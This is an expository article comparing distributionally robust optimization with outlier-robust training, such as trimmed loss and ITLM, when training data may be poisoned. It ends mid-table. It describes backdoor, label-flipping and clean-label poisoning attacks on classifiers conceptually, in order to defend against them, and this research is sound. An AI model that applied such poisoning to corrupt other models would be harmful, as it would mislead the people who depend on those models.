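# Distributionally robust optimization and outlier robustness when training data may be poisoned

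## Two kinds of robustness that treat high-loss examples in opposite ways

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains machine-learning models for conditions that may differ from those in the training data. It looks for the model with the smallest expected loss under the worst distribution in the ambiguity set, a chosen set of distributions around the training distribution. In practice, this usually means giving more weight to examples on which the model does badly. Outlier-robust training instead removes these examples or gives them less weight, because an example that the model cannot fit may be mislabeled or planted by an attacker.

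The two kinds of robustness have a common history. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write that Herbert Scarf is usually credited with the earliest work on DRO, a 1958 study of a newsvendor who must choose his stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. But they trace the phrase "distributional robustness" to the statistician Peter Huber, who used it in 1981 to mean protection against outliers in the data.

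### Loss, and the two reasons for a high one

A supervised model learns from examples z = (x, y), where x is an input such as a photograph and y is its label. The loss ℓ(θ; z) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on one example. Classifiers commonly use cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90%, about 1.5 when it is 22%, and about 3.0 when it is 5%.

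Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the parameters with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

θ_ERM = argmin_θ (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(θ; z_i)

Each example has weight 1/n, whatever its loss. Both kinds of robustness change those weights, and both commonly use the loss to decide how.

An example can have a high loss because it belongs to a rare group or because it is wrong. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) introduced a dataset called Waterbirds, which combines photographs of birds with new backgrounds so that most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. A model that relies on the background will classify a waterbird in a forest as a landbird, and the loss will be high because the label is "waterbird". The loss will also be high for an ordinary landbird in a forest that somebody has labeled "waterbird"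 by mistake. Giving more weight to the first example corrects the model, but giving more weight to the second makes it learn an error, and the loss alone is not enough to tell the two examples apart.

This overlap extends beyond one dataset of birds. Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, point out that mislabeled examples and correctly labeled but difficult ones both tend to have high loss and low confidence, and that models tend to learn both late in training. An example may be difficult because few others resemble it, because its class is very varied, or because it lies close to the boundary between two classes. Methods that use these signs to find label errors therefore also flag difficult examples. Conversely, *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) concludes that a method that repeats high-loss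 examples to help a minority can end up repeating mislabeled ones.

### Rare groups and subpopulation shift

Suppose the clean data come from several groups, with distribution P = Σ_g p_g P_g, where P_g is the distribution of examples within group g and p_g is the group's share. A subpopulation shift changes the shares between training and use, from p_g to some other q_g, but leaves each P_g unchanged. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, state the goal as minimizing the loss under the worst possible choice of q. Because the loss under any mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, it cannot exceed the largest of them, so the goal reduces to minimizing the loss on the worst group. Group DRO trains for this goal using groups the user has defined beforehand. The corresponding test measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.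 Yang and colleagues also count the case in which a group is missing from the training data, though reweighting training examples cannot help there.

Waterbirds shows why ERM neglects rare groups. Its 4,795 training images, by the count in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026), comprise 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A model that ignored the bird and went by the background alone would be right on 4,555 of these images, or 95%, and wrong on all the other 240. A better rule can therefore improve the average only slightly. When Sagawa and colleagues trained standard networks with ERM, they found wide gaps between average and worst-group accuracy on test data:

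| Dataset | Task | Smallest group in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | 56 of 4,795 (waterbirds on land) | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | hair color in photographs of faces | 1,387 of 162,770 (blond men) | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 1,521 of 206,175 (the sentence follows, and contains a negation) | 82.5% | 65.7% |

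From here on, a rare group is a legitimate group that makes up a small share of the training data, and α is the share of the smallest one (1.2% in Waterbirds and 0.9% in CelebA). If every training example had a group label, one could increase the weight of the rare groups directly, without using the loss. These labels are often unavailable because they cost too much to collect or would record private facts about people, and high loss then has to serve as a proxy for membership in a rare group.

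Loss helps identify rare or wrong training examples only while the model has not memorized them. The ERM networks of Sagawa and colleagues ended training with at least 99.9% accuracy on the training examples of even the worst group. They had memorized the rare examples without learning anything from them that carried over to new ones. At that point the loss is close to zero on nearly every training example, so it does little to distinguish the rare or wrong ones. Methods that rely on loss must measure it earlier in training or use a model that cannot memorize so freely. With a strong penalty on the size of its parameters, the ERM model for Waterbirds got only 35.7% of the worst group's training examples right, which made the loss informative again.

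### Contaminated training data

An outlier is a training example that does not come from the clean distribution, whether through error or attack. A poison is one that an attacker inserted or altered. The contamination rate ε is the fraction of the training data that consists of outliers. The standard model of contamination goes back to a 1964 paper by Huber, and Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, use it to study what outliers do to DRO:

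P_train = (1 − ε)P + ε·P̃

Here P̃ can be any distribution whatever, and ε is below one half.

*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) describes two restrictions on Huber's adversary, which knows the clean distribution P. It must choose P̃ without seeing the clean examples in the sample, and it can add outliers but cannot remove clean examples. The clean part of the training data is therefore still a fair sample of P, including its rare groups. A somewhat stronger adversary can also remove some clean data, because it may choose any P_train within a total variation distance of ε from P, meaning that no event's probability changes by more than ε.

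The strong contamination model drops both restrictions. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) defines it as drawing clean examples independently from P, then letting an adversary inspect them and replace a fraction ε with arbitrary points. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) attributes the extra difficulty to the adversary's ability to inspect the data and to remove points as well as add them. Removal is the greater threat to a rare group. At ε = 2%, a strong adversary could replace 95 of the Waterbirds images, including all 56 waterbirds on land, and no later weighting could recover them.

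Experiments in this field use several kinds of bad data. Random label errors can occur without an attacker. Forouzesh and Thiran simulate them by redrawing the labels of some examples at random from all the classes, so a redrawn label is sometimes still correct. In a label-flipping attack on one group, the attacker adds mislabeled examples of that group to lower the model's accuracy on it. A backdoor attack uses examples that contain a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, often with a wrong label, and the trained model then misclassifies any input that contains the trigger. In a clean-label targeted attack, the attacker slightly alters existing examples to make the model misclassify a few particular test inputs, but the labels stay correct, so checking them would not reveal the attack.

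In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) test all three attacks and define "attack success rate" differently for each. For the attack on one group, it is the relative drop in that group's accuracy. For the backdoor, it is the share of test images whose classification the trigger changes from right to wrong. For the clean-label attack, it is the share of target inputs that the model gets wrong. The contamination rates are low, at 2% for the group attack and 1% for the others, but 1% of Waterbirds is about 48 images, nearly the size of the smallest group. The clean-label poisons are made from images in the rarest group, so an example can be both rare and poisoned.

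### Contamination comes before the decision, shift after it

Li and colleagues arrange the whole process in a sequence:

clean distribution P → contaminated training distribution P_train → sample P̂ → shifted test distribution P_test

Under strong contamination, the adversary acts after the sample is drawn but before the learner sees any data. The learner sees only the sample P̂ and chooses θ before the last step. In that step, the distribution shifts away from the clean distribution P, not from the contaminated one.

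Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, explain the difference between the two fields by the place of the decision in this sequence. They describe each field as a game between a statistician and an opponent, "nature". In DRO the statistician moves first. She commits herself to θ, and nature then picks the test distribution from an ambiguity set B(P̂) around the sample, with her choice in view. She has no further move in which to repair the damage, so she prepares for the worst:

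min_θ max_{Q ∈ B(P̂)} E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)]

In robust statistics nature moves first. The contamination is already in the sample when the statistician chooses, and it cannot get worse in reply to her choice. She can try to undo it. Blanchet and colleagues let her consider a set R(P̂) of distributions that might have been there before the contamination, and take the one that is most favorable to her model:

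min_θ min_{Q ∈ R(P̂)} E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)]

They call the min–max rule pessimistic and the min–min rule optimistic. When Q ranges over reweightings of the sample, the inner maximum moves weight onto high-loss examples, while the inner minimum moves weight off them. The simplest case of the minimum is trimming, which drops a fixed fraction of the sample, starting with the highest-loss examples.

Some very old and cautious estimators have this optimistic form. Blanchet and colleagues cite a result by Jiang and Xie on estimating the center of a set of numbers. The loss of each number is its squared distance from the estimate, and the statistician chooses both the estimate and the weights w_i to minimize the weighted sum of losses, subject to Σ_i 1/w_i = n². The best weight for a number is then inversely proportional to its distance from the estimate. With those weights, the objective becomes the square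 of the average absolute distance, which the median minimizes. A single extreme observation hardly moves the median, though it can move the mean arbitrarily far.

This optimism requires restricting R(P̂), since otherwise the statistician could choose whatever distribution made her model look best. Blanchet and colleagues use work by Zhu and others to show that a min–min estimate of a mean can have the best achievable error, given the contamination rate, the number of dimensions and the sample size. The result assumes that the clean data have light tails and confines R(P̂) to "resilient" distributions, roughly those whose mean moves little when one deletes any small fraction of the points. A small group far from everything else violates that condition, because deleting it moves the mean. The guarantee therefore assumes, among other things, that the clean data contain no such group.

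The order of moves thus gives a clear rule for a training set that faces only contamination or only shift. When both are possible, it still shows how to treat each problem, but not which high-loss examples belong to which. Li and colleagues therefore model the two errors separately and propose two checks on any method meant to handle both. The method should reduce to ordinary outlier-robust learning if the ambiguity set shrinks to a single distribution, and to ordinary DRO if there are no outliers. According to Li and colleagues, many earlier proposals fail at least one of these checks.

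### An illustration with 100 training examples

A small invented dataset makes it possible to compare the methods by arithmetic. It has 100 training examples, and the losses are those of one fixed model partway through training:

| Examples | Number | Loss | Loss in the reversed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Rare group | 6 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Poisons | 4 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Here α is 6% and ε is 4%. The ERM loss is (90 × 0.1 + 6 × 1.5 + 4 × 3.0)/100 = 0.30. Each example has 1% of the weight, so the poisons have 4%, although they contribute 12 of the 30 units of total loss. In the reversed case the ERM loss is (90 × 0.1 + 6 × 3.0 + 4 × 1.5)/100 = 0.33, and the poisons still have 4% of the weight. These figures describe a single step, because in actual training the losses would change once a method changed the weights and updated the model.

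The reversed case is included because poisons need not be the hardest examples in a dataset. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues sort existing defenses partly by whether they assume poisons are hard or easy to learn. The defenses that assume poisons are easy to learn are meant for strong adversaries. Their experiments suggest that poisons can be as hard to learn as rare-group examples, especially when the attacker can insert only a few.

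## The case for giving high-loss examples more weight

ERM can leave a rare group with much higher losses than everyone else because that group adds little to the average loss. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) points out that this gap can grow. People whom a system serves badly tend to stop using it, so they supply less of the data for the next round of training, and the retrained model serves those who remain even worse. In one of the paper's simulations, two groups start with 1,000 users each and a classifier that is about equally accurate on both. Chance fluctuations make one group slightly smaller, each retraining by ERM then favors the larger group, and after 500 rounds the smaller group has almost vanished from the data.

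The same property that makes the median resistant to outliers can make it neglect a minority. Hashimoto and colleagues consider a population with 90% of its members near −1 and 10% near 1. The median, which minimizes the average absolute distance, is about −1, which is right for the majority but off by about 2 for the minority. The estimate that minimizes the loss of the worse-off group is 0, halfway between the two groups. Ignoring the 10% is useful if those points are contamination, but it is a failure if they are people with a claim to good service.

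Hashimoto and colleagues connect their preference for the worst-off group to the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how the worst-off fare under them. They accept that their method is open to the usual criticisms of Rawls, including that his approach is extremely risk-averse.

Training can use losses to protect the worst-off group when nobody has recorded who belongs to it. A group the model fails on must have a high average loss, whatever its members have in common, so controlling the high-loss tail protects it. This requires a lower bound on group size but no list of groups, and it also protects groups that nobody thought to define.

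### CVaR and χ²-DRO

CVaR and χ²-DRO differ in their ambiguity sets. Each set contains every distribution Q whose divergence D(Q‖P) from the data distribution P is within a chosen radius. A model's DRO risk is its highest expected loss over the distributions in the set.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) results from letting Q be any distribution that gives no example more than 1/α times its probability under P. In a sample of n examples, no weight can then exceed 1/(αn). The worst Q puts this maximum on the αn examples with the highest losses and nothing on the rest, so CVaR_α is the average loss over the worst fraction α. One can also write it as a minimum over a threshold η, which is called its dual form:

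CVaR_α(θ) = min_η { η + (1/α) E_P[max(ℓ(θ; z) − η, 0)] }

The best η is a loss level that separates the worst fraction α from the rest. In the illustration with 100 training examples and α = 0.10, the worst ten are the four poisons and the six rare examples, with an average loss of (4 × 3.0 + 6 × 1.5)/10 = 2.1. The dual form gives the same value at η = 1, since 1 + 10 × (0.04 × 2.0 + 0.06 × 0.5) = 2.1. The dual form is practical for training because, once η is fixed, it contains only an ordinary average over the data, which suits the usual gradient descent on small batches.

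χ²-DRO, the version that Hashimoto and colleagues use, limits the average squared change in the weights instead of the largest weight. Its divergence is D(Q‖P) = E_P[(dQ/dP − 1)²], where dQ/dP is the factor by which Q changes the weight of an example, and its radius is (1/α − 1)². The dual form is

R_χ²(θ) = min_η { η + C · (E_P[max(ℓ(θ; z) − η, 0)²])^(1/2) }, with C = (1 + (1/α − 1)²)^(1/2)

Examples with losses below η again get no weight. Above η, the weight grows in proportion to ℓ − η, so even within the tail, χ²-DRO gives more weight to examples with larger losses.

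Both risks are upper bounds on the loss of the worst group, as long as α is no larger than the share of the smallest group:

worst-group risk ≤ CVaR_α ≤ χ²-DRO risk

The left-hand inequality holds for any group with share p_g ≥ α. The group's distribution P_g is P restricted to the group and scaled up by 1/p_g, so it never gives an example more than 1/α times its original weight. P_g is therefore one of the distributions over which CVaR takes the worst case, so CVaR is at least the expected loss under P_g.

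The right-hand inequality holds because the χ² ambiguity set contains the CVaR set. If dQ/dP never exceeds 1/α, the average of its square under P is at most 1/α, so the divergence is at most 1/α − 1. This is within the radius (1/α − 1)² whenever α is at most one half, which is always true when α is the proportion of the smallest of two or more separate groups.

A model with a low CVaR therefore has a low loss on every group of share α or more. This bound can be loose, though Hashimoto and colleagues note that it is nearly exact if losses vary much more between groups than within them. At worst, the tail consists of a few members of a group that does well on average, and training focuses on a group that did not need it.

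### Group DRO

If the training examples do have group labels, one can take the worst case over groups directly. Sagawa and colleagues keep a weight q_g for each group and alternate two updates. One multiplies each group's weight by a factor that grows with its current loss ℓ_g, then rescales the weights to sum to one:

q_g ← q_g · exp(ν ℓ_g) / Σ_h q_h · exp(ν ℓ_h)

The other update moves θ a small step in the direction that lowers Σ_g q_g ℓ_g. The constant ν sets how fast the weights change. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses are 1.5 and 0.1, and ν is 0.1. Each weight update multiplies the ratio of their weights by e^0.14, or about 1.15. If the losses stayed constant, the worse group would have 94% of the weight after 20 updates. In real training, that group's loss falls as its weight rises, which slows the shift.

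An earlier algorithm switched to whichever group had the highest loss at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their version shifts weight between groups gradually. For convex losses, they prove that its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. Their algorithm takes less than 5% longer to run than ordinary training.

### Just Train Twice

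Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, propose a simpler method for training data without group labels. Their procedure, JTT, runs as follows:

1. Train a model by ERM for a limited number of steps, T, so that it cannot memorize the training data.
2. Put every training example that this model misclassifies into an "error set".
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in the error set λ times and every other example once.
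4. Train a second model on the new set by ERM.
5. Try several values of T and λ, and keep the model with the best worst-group accuracy on a small validation set that does have group labels.

On Waterbirds, a briefly trained model relies on the background and misclassifies many of the waterbirds on land, so they end up in the error set. JTT chooses this set once, whereas CVaR recomputes the worst examples at every training step. JTT also gives every example in the error set the same weight, whatever its loss. A two-class model misclassifies an example when its loss exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, so in the illustration the error set would contain the six rare examples and the four poisons. With λ = 20, the poisons would have 80/290 of the weight, or 28%. Their share is the same in the reversed case, where the rare examples have the higher losses.

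### The original gains and what followed

In an early test on text autocomplete, Hashimoto and colleagues trained simple language models on tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English, then had 1,000 crowdworkers type tweets with the models' help. The researchers used the workers' answers about the system to simulate user departures and the resulting changes in the two groups over time. With χ²-DRO in place of ERM, median satisfaction in the minority group rose from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, and the share who would keep using the system rose from 0.70 to 0.85. The majority's figures fell slightly.

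Sagawa and colleagues reported larger gains for group DRO in 2019. They tuned each method for worst-group accuracy on validation data and included a baseline that gives every group the same fixed total weight:

| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, equal group weights | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
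| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

Equalizing the groups' weights produced most of the gain on the two image datasets, and adapting the weights to the losses added a few points. On MultiNLI, only adapting the weights to the losses helped.

JTT recovered much of this benefit without group labels in the training data. Liu and colleagues found that, averaged over these three datasets and CivilComments (online comments labeled as toxic or not), JTT raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 percentage points over ERM, closing 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. It also did much better than CVaR. This result required group labels in the validation set, so JTT reduces the need for outside information but does not remove it.

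Later results are less favorable. *Focus on the Common Good* (Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi, 2021) reports that group DRO does worse than ERM on several other datasets with subpopulation shift. Zhai's doctoral thesis, *Contextures* (2025), cites a large empirical comparison in which reweighting methods did no better than ERM on most real datasets. The comparison's explanation for earlier reports of success was that their ERM baselines were poorly tuned.

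Zhai also gives a theoretical reason why reweighting may achieve nothing. In a linear regression model with more parameters than training examples, each step of gradient descent changes the parameters by a weighted sum of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such change fits every label exactly, so training that drives the loss to zero must end there. The weights affect the path of training but not the final model. Zhai extends the result to very wide neural networks, assuming each example's weight converges to a positive value. In a small demonstration with six images of handwritten digits, ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same linear model.

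Defenders of DRO can reply that the remedy is regularization, meaning any constraint that keeps the model from fitting its training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues had found the same problem in their own experiments. With standard settings, ERM reached 41.1% accuracy on CelebA's worst group, and group DRO did no better. A much stronger penalty on the size of the parameters raised group DRO to 86.7% and lowered ERM to 37.8%. On Waterbirds, the same change left group DRO at 84.6% and ERM at 21.3%. A regularized model cannot fit every example, so it matters which ones it fits, and ERM fits the rare ones poorly. This is consistent with Zhai's analysis, in which the methods give different results once regularization is strong enough to keep the training loss well above zero.

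### How much weight outliers can take

The same mechanism that helps a rare group also helps an outlier. Under CVaR_α no example can have a weight above 1/(αn), so εn outliers can together have at most ε/α. Since weights sum to one, the bound is

weight of the outliers ≤ min(1, ε/α)

The outliers reach this limit when they all fall within the worst fraction α or when they fill that fraction. In the illustration, setting α to 0.10 raises the poisoned examples' share of the weight from 4% to 40%. In the reversed case, CVaR is 2.4, but the share is still 40% because the worst ten examples are the same.

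A smaller α makes the result depend more on which examples are harder. At α = 0.06, the true share of the rare group, if the poisons are harder, the six highest-loss examples are four poisons and two rare ones, and the poisons receive 67% of the weight. If the rare examples are harder, all six are rare and the poisons receive no weight. α has to be small to protect small groups, but reducing it raises the maximum share of the weight that outliers can receive. Protecting the smallest group in Waterbirds requires an α of about 1.2%, and at a contamination rate ε of 1%, outliers could then receive about 86% of the weight. They can receive all of it once ε is as large as α.

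χ²-DRO with the radius (1/α − 1)² is more exposed. The divergence needed to move all weight onto a fraction p of the data is 1/p − 1. For α = 0.10 the radius is 81, which is enough for any fraction above about 1.2%. In the illustration the four poisons therefore take all of the weight, and the risk is 3.0. Part of this exposure comes from a radius larger than the guarantee requires, since a radius of 1/α − 1 already includes every group of share α. With that smaller radius the risk is about 2.23 and the poisons have 54% of the weight, still more than under CVaR.

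Group DRO instead weights whole groups. If ε_g is the fraction of outliers within group g, the outliers' total weight is Σ_g q_g ε_g, which cannot exceed the largest ε_g. An outlier with a very large loss gains weight only by raising its group's average loss, and it shares that weight with the rest of the group. The outliers' total weight therefore depends on which groups they are in. If the four poisons in the illustration carry the rare group's label, that group has ten members and an average loss of 2.1, so it gets all of the weight in the worst case, and the poisons get 40%. If they carry the common group's label, that group's average loss is only 21/94, or 0.22. The rare group, with an average of 1.5, then gets all of the weight, and the poisons get none.

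This protects large groups much better than small ones. If an attacker added 48 images to Waterbirds, or 1% of the training set, those images would make up 5% of a group of 1,000 but 46% of the waterbirds on land. The protection also depends on the group labels being right, and an attacker who can alter the data may be able to choose them.

### Does the extra sensitivity buy anything?

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, argue that DRO often does not make classifiers more robust. They study DRO with f-divergences, a family that includes the χ²-divergence. Their argument starts from the difference between the training loss and the test error, which counts every mistake as 1 and every correct answer as 0. The most an adversary can do to raise the test error by reweighting the data is to move weight onto mistakes, which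 all count equally. In the simplest case, CVaR_α, a model with error rate e has a worst-case error of min(1, e/α). As long as that value is below 1, the model with the lowest worst-case error is the one with the lowest ordinary error.

Training uses a smoother loss, such as cross-entropy, that depends on the size of a mistake. For this case, Hu and colleagues prove that any stationary point of DRO is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which penalizes large losses more heavily. They conclude that the steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers but does not, in general, make it more robust to a change in distribution.

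Their argument weakens the case for DRO over arbitrary reweightings, but it does not rule out that a steeper loss could help a particular group. The theorem about test error concerns an adversary who can select individual mistakes, whereas worst-group accuracy concerns groups defined in advance. A model that cannot fit every example may well do better on a rare group if training penalizes large losses more. Zhai reports such a case on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy was 66.4% with CVaR and 67.8% with χ²-DRO, against 53.9% with ERM. However, average accuracy fell from 95.0% with ERM to 82.8% with CVaR and 83.9% with χ²-DRO. On CivilComments, the three methods' worst-group accuracies were within two points of each other.

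Hu and colleagues restricted the adversary by assuming some structure in the shift. Sagawa and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues' paper as an early proposal of group DRO and give a similar reason for using it. Group DRO allows large shifts, but only in the shares of a few known groups, so its worst case is less likely to be a collection of unrelated mistakes.

### Evidence from ordinary noise

Outliers can cause problems even when no attacker has poisoned the data. Zhai and colleagues tested ERM, CVaR and χ²-DRO on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. They used 5,049 training examples, a small neural network and four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. On the original data, both DRO methods had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated from one pass through the data to the next. Their training and test losses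 still fell steadily, so a failure to minimize the objective was not the cause.

The researchers then trained a new model with ERM five times, each time deleting the 200 examples with the highest losses. On the remaining 4,049 examples, both DRO methods became stable and outperformed ERM. When the researchers flipped 20% of the labels in this reduced set, ERM got only slightly worse, but the DRO methods lost much of their accuracy and became unstable again.

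The label flips are the more convincing part of the experiment because the researchers knew which labels were wrong. They didn't know whether the 1,000 examples they deleted, a fifth of the training set, had wrong labels, and they acknowledge that the procedure might remove good examples and keep bad ones. In data on reoffending, a high loss may only mean that someone with an unpromising record did not reoffend. The deletions show that DRO depends heavily on the hardest examples, whether or not these are errors.

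The size of the damage also depends on when training stops. When Zhai selects the best model from each run by worst-group accuracy on validation data, worst-group accuracy on the original COMPAS data is 68.8% for ERM, 68.2% for CVaR and 67.3% for χ²-DRO. These differences are small. The instability during training is a more serious concern, because someone without group labels cannot tell when to stop. On CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy during training was 21.5 points for CVaR and 19.1 for χ²-DRO, compared with 8.6 for ERM.

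Group labels do not solve the problem if one group is noisier than the others. Piratla and colleagues generated three groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples, labeled them all by the same simple rule, and then flipped 20% of the training labels in one of the two large groups. When they trained a linear classifier with group DRO, the noisy group always had the highest loss, so it received all of the weight, and the clean minority group that group DRO should have protected received none. Examples with flipped labels made up 9% of the data but received 20% of the weight.

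Piratla and colleagues compared group DRO with their own method, which favors the group whose training step most reduces the average loss over all groups. The highest test loss of any group was 0.25 with their method and 0.35 with group DRO. The learned parameters also varied less between runs with their method, with a variance of 0.32 instead of 1.88. A similar experiment with images of digits and a deep network showed the same trend.

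Regularization cannot help group DRO here. The noisy group's loss stayed high because the linear classifier was already too simple to memorize the flipped labels. When 20% of a group's labels are flipped at random, even a model that knows the correct rule and the noise rate has an expected cross-entropy of about 0.50 on that group, while its loss on a clean group can approach zero. Extra weight cannot remove this difference. Strong regularization keeps losses high on rare examples, so DRO gives them more weight, but it also keeps losses high on mislabeled examples. The defenders' reply therefore explains why DRO sometimes fails to improve on ERM, but it does not answer the objection about outliers.

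Hashimoto and colleagues had recognized the conflict when they proposed χ²-DRO for unknown groups. They warned that "high loss groups created by an adversary can easily resemble a minority group", and that noise or an attack makes their upper bound on the worst group's loss much looser. They left open whether an algorithm could be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers.

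## The case for discarding high-loss examples

Robust statistics starts from the problem that bad data can easily ruin an average. An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of the data that an adversary must corrupt to make the estimate arbitrarily bad. Blanchet and colleagues give the breakdown point as 1/n for the mean, so one bad example among n is enough, and about one half for the median.

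ERM minimizes an average, so it has the same weakness whenever the loss has no upper limit, but the weakness is worse in DRO. If one of the four poisons in the 100-example illustration had a loss of 1,000 instead of 3.0, the ERM loss would rise from 0.30 to 10.27, and CVaR with α = 0.10 would rise from 2.1 to 101.8. Training could then lower either objective more by fitting this one example than by fitting the other 99 perfectly.

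Huber's 1964 loss for estimating a mean limits each example's influence on the estimate. It grows with the square of the error up to a threshold k and only linearly beyond it, so its slope, which determines that influence, never exceeds k. But many examples that shift the estimate in the same direction can still have a large combined effect, and this gets worse in high dimensions. If one takes the median of each coordinate separately, the squared error due to contamination can grow in proportion to dε², where d is the number of dimensions. Blanchet and colleagues describe an algorithm that avoids this growth by repeatedly discarding points until the rest behave like clean data, then taking the mean.

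The argument from a single outlier is weaker for some classifiers. In a linear model trained with cross-entropy, the size of an example's input limits its gradient. Pixel values are bounded, so one poisoned image cannot move the model arbitrarily far. A few hundred can still plant a backdoor, as an experiment described below shows.

### The trimmed loss

Trimming gives the highest-loss examples no influence at all. If τ is the fraction to discard, the trimmed loss is the lowest average loss over any set S that contains a fraction 1 − τ of the n examples:

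T_τ(θ) = min_{S: |S| = (1 − τ)n} (1/|S|) Σ_{i∈S} ℓ(θ; z_i)

For a fixed model, the best S consists of the examples with the lowest losses. Training minimizes the trimmed loss over θ, so it chooses the model and the kept examples together. In linear regression with squared errors, this is the established method of least trimmed squares, whose breakdown point can approach one half.

Trimming removes a poisoned example if the model fits it badly, so the attacker gains nothing by making it more extreme. Any poisoned example that remains has a loss no higher than the cutoff, which limits what the attacker can make the model learn from it.

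In the illustration, the result depends on the trimmed fraction and on which examples are harder:

| Case | Trimmed | Examples removed | Trimmed loss | Weight of rare group | Weight of poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4% | 4 poisons | 0.19 | 6.3% | 0% |
| Original | 10% | 4 poisons, 6 rare | 0.10 | 0% | 0% |
| Reversed | 4% | 4 rare | 0.22 | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Reversed | 10% | 4 poisons, 6 rare | 0.10 | 0% | 0% |

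Trimming 4% is ideal in the original case because it removes exactly the poisoned examples, and the resulting loss of 0.19 is the average over the 96 clean ones. Trimming 10% gives a lower loss only because it leaves out the rare group. The trimmed loss never rises as τ increases, so it cannot be used to choose τ.

In the reversed case, trimming 4% removes four of the six rare examples and none of the poisons, but the poisons gain very little weight. No kept example can have a weight above 1/((1 − τ)n), so the poisons can have at most ε/(1 − τ) of the total, which is 4.2% here, compared with 40% under CVaR with α = 0.10. Trimming the wrong examples therefore mainly harms the rare group and leaves the attacker with about as much weight as under ERM. This is a strong argument for trimming over DRO when poisoning is the main concern.

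### Iterative trimming and what it guarantees

Finding the exact minimum of the trimmed loss is computationally hard in general, even for linear regression. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, propose an approximation, ITLM, that alternates between choosing examples and training:

1. Train a model on all the examples.
2. Compute every example's loss under the current model, and keep the fraction 1 − τ with the lowest losses.
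3. Train on the kept examples, either continuing from the current model or starting afresh.
4. Return to step 2 for a fixed number of rounds. Each round scores all the examples again, so a discarded one can come back.

If step 3 always found the best model for the kept examples, neither step could raise the trimmed loss. The procedure would then converge, but possibly to a poor solution.

For linear regression, Shen and Sanghavi prove that ITLM approaches the true parameters θ*. The outliers may have arbitrary outputs y, but their inputs x must be genuine. The clean share of the data must exceed a certain constant, the kept fraction must be smaller than the clean share, and the number of examples must be at least of order d log d. Each round then at least halves the distance to θ*, up to an error that depends on σ, the noise in the clean outputs:

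‖θ_{t+1} − θ*‖ ≤ ½‖θ_t − θ*‖ + (a term proportional to σ)

The last term does not vanish with more data. In simulations with 100-dimensional inputs and large noise, ITLM's error did not fall as the sample grew. The exact trimmed-loss estimator converges to the true coefficients in linear regression, so the remaining error comes from ITLM's approximation of it. Shen and Sanghavi extend their analysis to generalized linear models, which pass a linear prediction through a known function, but not to networks that learn their own features.

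The proof requires every sufficiently large subset of the examples to vary enough to determine all the parameters. This requirement can fail if some feature occurs only in a small group, because a subset without that group contains no information about the feature's parameter.

A second theorem is more worrying for rare groups. It covers data in which different shares of the examples follow different linear rules. If ITLM keeps a smaller fraction of the examples than the share that follows one rule, and starts close enough to that rule, it converges toward that rule and ignores the others. Shen and Sanghavi treat the examples that follow other rules as bad data, but the proof does not require those examples to be wrong. ITLM would ignore a legitimate minority whose labels relate differently to the inputs in the same way.

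### Why networks tend to fit wrong labels late

For deep networks, the case for ITLM rests on Shen and Sanghavi's observation that, early in training, models had higher training accuracy on clean examples than on bad ones. They found this in all four settings they examined: random label errors, systematic label errors, an image generator trained on two mixed datasets, and a backdoor attack.

With label errors, this may happen because the correct label is still the most common one. Suppose that 40% of the cat photographs in a ten-class dataset have a random wrong label. The other 60% are still labeled "cat", and each of the nine wrong labels appears on only about 4.4%. A network that starts with patterns shared by many examples will learn to answer "cat" first, and the mislabeled photographs will then have high losses until the network memorizes them one by one. If all the mislabeled photographs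 are labeled "dog", they have a stronger combined effect on training, but "cat" is still the more common label.

ITLM uses this early period by stopping its first few rounds of training before the network can memorize the errors. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, it recovered much of the accuracy that label errors had cost:

| Label errors | ERM | ITLM | Training on clean examples only |
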